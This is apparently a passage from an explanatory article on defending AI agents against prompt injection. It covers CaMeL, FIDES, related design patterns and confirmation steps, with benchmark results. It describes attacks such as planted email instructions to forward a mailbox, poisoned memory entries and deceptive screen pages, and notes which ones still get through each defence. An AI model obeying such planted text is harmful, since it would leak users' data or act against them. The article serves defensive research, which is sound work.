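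Software can also limit the assistant to the tools each task needs. In tests by Yu and colleagues, turning off unneeded tools cut the attack success rate on gpt-oss-120b from 26% to 6%, and the model completed slightly more tasks. The software has to choose the tools before the assistant reads any outside text. This defence can't stop an attack that needs only the tools left on, which may be why some attacks still worked.

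MCP lets the maker of a tool state whether it only reads, whether it contacts the outside world and whether it can destroy anything. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 post, suggests basing rules on these statements. An agent could freely use a tool that only reads and does not contact the outside world. It could use a web search only if the search terms contained nothing private, and would ask the user before any destructive action. A wrong statement from the tool's maker would defeat the rule, so the person installing the tool still has to trust its source.

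A sandbox may have few drawbacks if the programs inside it need few files and connections. But Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that it can't keep data secret if a program legitimately receives the data and then includes it in its results. If a company puts its customer list in the sandbox to produce a chart, it also has to control where the chart goes.

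If a separate session reads mail and passes a free-text summary to the main assistant, a planted instruction may travel with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore restrict what the reading model can return. In their example, an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be mistaken for an invoice and sent, but it can't make the assistant send other files.

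### Six designs

That example follows one of six design patterns in the paper. All six share the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so each pattern makes the assistant somewhat less flexible.

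| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the assistant can't summarise mail either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
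| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own item |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the software fetches any data | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed | Influence the model until its removal |

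For a mail and calendar assistant, the paper recommends planning first, using two models, or writing a program. It argues that such an assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. If the user asks to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant can decide in advance to read the calendar and then email the boss. A planted calendar event can't add another action, but it can alter the schedule that the boss receives.

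### One request through CaMeL

Google DeepMind published CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025. It combines two models with a record of where every piece of data came from. Each piece of data has a tag, called a capability, that lists its sources and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the system with an example, adapted here to email. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in recent mail and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

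1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a three-line program that reads the recent emails, asks another model to find Bob's address in them, and sends the message to that address.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. It fetches the emails and tags them with their sources and permitted readers. The planning model doesn't see them.
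3. The second model reads the emails and returns an address. This model has no tools. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the emails and stores it, again without showing it to the planning model.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules. One rule might forbid sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted source.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it, but the model cannot forward anything and the program has no forwarding step. The attacker can at most make the model return the wrong address, and the rule in step 4 would stop the message from going there.

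The same rule would stop the legitimate request, because Bob's real address came from an email too. The company could write an exception for addresses in its own directory, but that wouldn't help if Bob is a new customer. CaMeL therefore gives a firm guarantee about which actions outside text can cause, but its protection against altered details depends on rules that somebody has to write. It also can't make a summary accurate if the email contains a lie.

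*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original 2025 tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than markers, repeated requests or turning off unneeded tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since found limits that the tests didn't cover and have tried the design on newer models.

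### What succeeded CaMeL in 2026

CaMeL checks its rules when the assistant is about to use a tool, so a long task may fail at the last step, after most of the work is done. CaMeLoT, published in September, checks the planning model's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against the rules. A rule might require that approval always come before a certain action. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and rewrites the program.

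CaMeLoT can catch a missing approval before the program runs, but some rules depend on facts known only while it runs, so CaMeL's later checks remain necessary. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops in a way that can make it reject safe programs. Nikolaou and colleagues accept this to avoid missing a dangerous path.

An assistant made up of several agents can be unsafe even if each agent runs CaMeL correctly, because text that one agent handles as data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. In their October paper, Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can pass results to one another freely.

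The repair, called multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction channel. OpenClaw similarly has a separate channel for contact data, but it still passes the labelled data to the model that chooses the actions, whereas multi-CaMeL withholds data from the receiving agent's planning model.

The researchers adapted AgentDojo to several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

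GPT-5.5's zero is an estimate from fixed attacks, and a better attack might succeed. Multi-CaMeL's design doesn't depend on how good the attack is, so its zero is a check that the software works as designed. But the tests used no rules about the data itself, so they don't show how well multi-CaMeL would stop an altered address or amount.

Multi-CaMeL still makes assistants considerably less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of about 25 percentage points across the five models, and by about 14 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Almost all of the loss came from CaMeL itself, and the new channels added less than one point. Models that are better at planning seem to lose less from having to write a program before seeing any data.

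Assistants that operate a screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model has to prepare for pages it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a program that covered many possible situations, such as a cookie notice appearing. These programs contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five for AgentDojo. The protected assistants kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

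Outside content could no longer add a new action, but a deceptive page could still trick the assistant into choosing the wrong one of its prepared actions. Rules about data help less here than with email. "Send this message to Bob" has a clear meaning that software can check, whereas a click on the screen might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tested ways of cross-checking what the assistant sees, but these only lower the chance of a mistake.

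### FIDES and labels on data

Microsoft's FIDES also records where data came from, but it lets the assistant plan as it goes. It labels every piece of data with whether the source is trusted and who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how these labels pass to anything the assistant makes from the data, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document counts as untrusted.

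If the assistant reads an untrusted email directly, everything it does afterwards is suspect. FIDES therefore stores the email outside the main model's context and gives the model only a reference to it. A second model without tools can answer questions about the email, and FIDES can restrict the form of the answer.

For example, the user might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put the meeting in the calendar. The second model tells the main model only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the main model creates the event, and the second model fills in the date and participants without showing them to the main model. An attacker could still add a false meeting to the calendar, but could not use a yes or no answer to pass further instructions to the main model. A strict rule against any influence from untrusted text would forbid even this answer,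 so the developer has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The second label can prevent leaks even when nobody has planted an instruction. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an assistant to answer unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another, from Marco, asks about them, but Marco isn't entitled to see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the assistant must ask before sending it to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the assistant could have replied without asking.

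Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. FIDES and its rules cut the number of successful attacks from 152 with no protection to zero. The same rules also stopped every attack on an ordinary assistant that read everything directly, but with the rules in place, that assistant completed fewer tasks than FIDES in three of the four settings.

| Setting | No protection | Ordinary assistant with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
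|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Bank | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In tests without attacks, the average share of tasks completed across the four settings fell from 84% with no protection to 50% with FIDES. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, used the stored references better than GPT-4o and completed 68% of the travel tasks in these tests, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Both models are old, so FIDES would probably reduce a current model's completion rate by less.

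Some of the lost tasks are ones that FIDES is supposed to block, such as reading a file and making the payment specified in it. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the content of the data in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in 44% of its banking tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail assistant to lose little usefulness under strict isolation, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation also makes the assistant ignore genuine approvals. The 5% figure helps to settle this disagreement in favour of isolation for routine office work. But benchmark tasks tend to be neater than real requests, and an assistant that handles invoices is closer to the banking case.

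In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and have powerful tools, and describes it as unnecessary if the worst result is a wrong answer. FIDES adds some work to every tool call, and hiding untrusted text requires a second model.

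The biggest weakness of FIDES may be that, by default, it treats data as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label the tool it came from. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more tasks, and Microsoft has asked developers which they prefer. If the tool that loads saved memories has no label, an entry that a stranger planted a month earlier would also be loaded as trusted.

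Published research has paid little attention to defences against such delayed attacks. Chu sorted the literature up to April 2026 by the part of the system involved and by how long an attack takes to have its effect. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, although three of those seven had documented attacks. The exact counts are uncertain because one person did all the sorting. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that carry over between sessions, but 2026 studies of planted memories have begun to fill that gap.

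### Asking the user

A confirmation step can stop any attack that the user recognises, and it works without labels or a second model. But it guarantees only that the assistant will ask the user before acting. If mail assistant users approved dangerous requests as often as testers did in Anthropic's study of a coding agent, about 86 of every 100 attacks that reached this step would succeed.

The rate would probably differ for email, where the user can at least understand the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reviewing a draft takes little effort on a computer but much more by voice. They also warn that people without technical knowledge can't judge many computer commands. Even a careful reader may miss data concealed in a draft.

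An attacker could use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, even though messages to colleagues don't send data out of the company. Requiring confirmation for every message, including internal ones, means the assistant can't send such a request without the user's approval, but it also gives the user more confirmation requests to read.

Microsoft argues that frequent approval requests wear down people's attention and take away the independence that makes agents useful. It gives no measurements, though the result of the Anthropic study is consistent with this claim. Microsoft proposes asking only when the labels show a conflict, as with the reply to Marco, and showing the user where the untrusted data came from or who else would be able to read something. The version in the Agent Framework so far names only the tool and the label that caused the block,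 and Microsoft says it needs better ways to explain why the user has to decide.

A developer can also set FIDES to block such actions outright. Blocking suits rare and dangerous actions, such as sending a password outside the company. Blocking ordinary replies to customers would make the assistant tiresome to use, and the user might switch the protection off.

### What users and companies can turn on

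Microsoft also built experimental support for these labels into GitHub Copilot CLI, but it doesn't yet cover all of that agent's tools. Both Copilot CLI and the Agent Framework are products for developers, separate from the Copilot app that reads an office worker's mail.

Most protections from other companies either remove an ability, as the logged-out mode of OpenAI's Atlas does, or ask for approval, as Gemini does before risky actions. The company controls for Claude Desktop can do either. Unlike both kinds of protection, CaMeL and FIDES track data from a stranger's email to the action it influences.

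Official advice, such as David C's for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also assumes that some attacks will succeed. Microsoft has a similar rule of thumb that a mistake or a planted instruction can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. Users can apply this rule without knowing anything about models. Before connecting a mailbox with permission to send, they can ask what a stranger could do with the same permission and whether read-only access would be enough.
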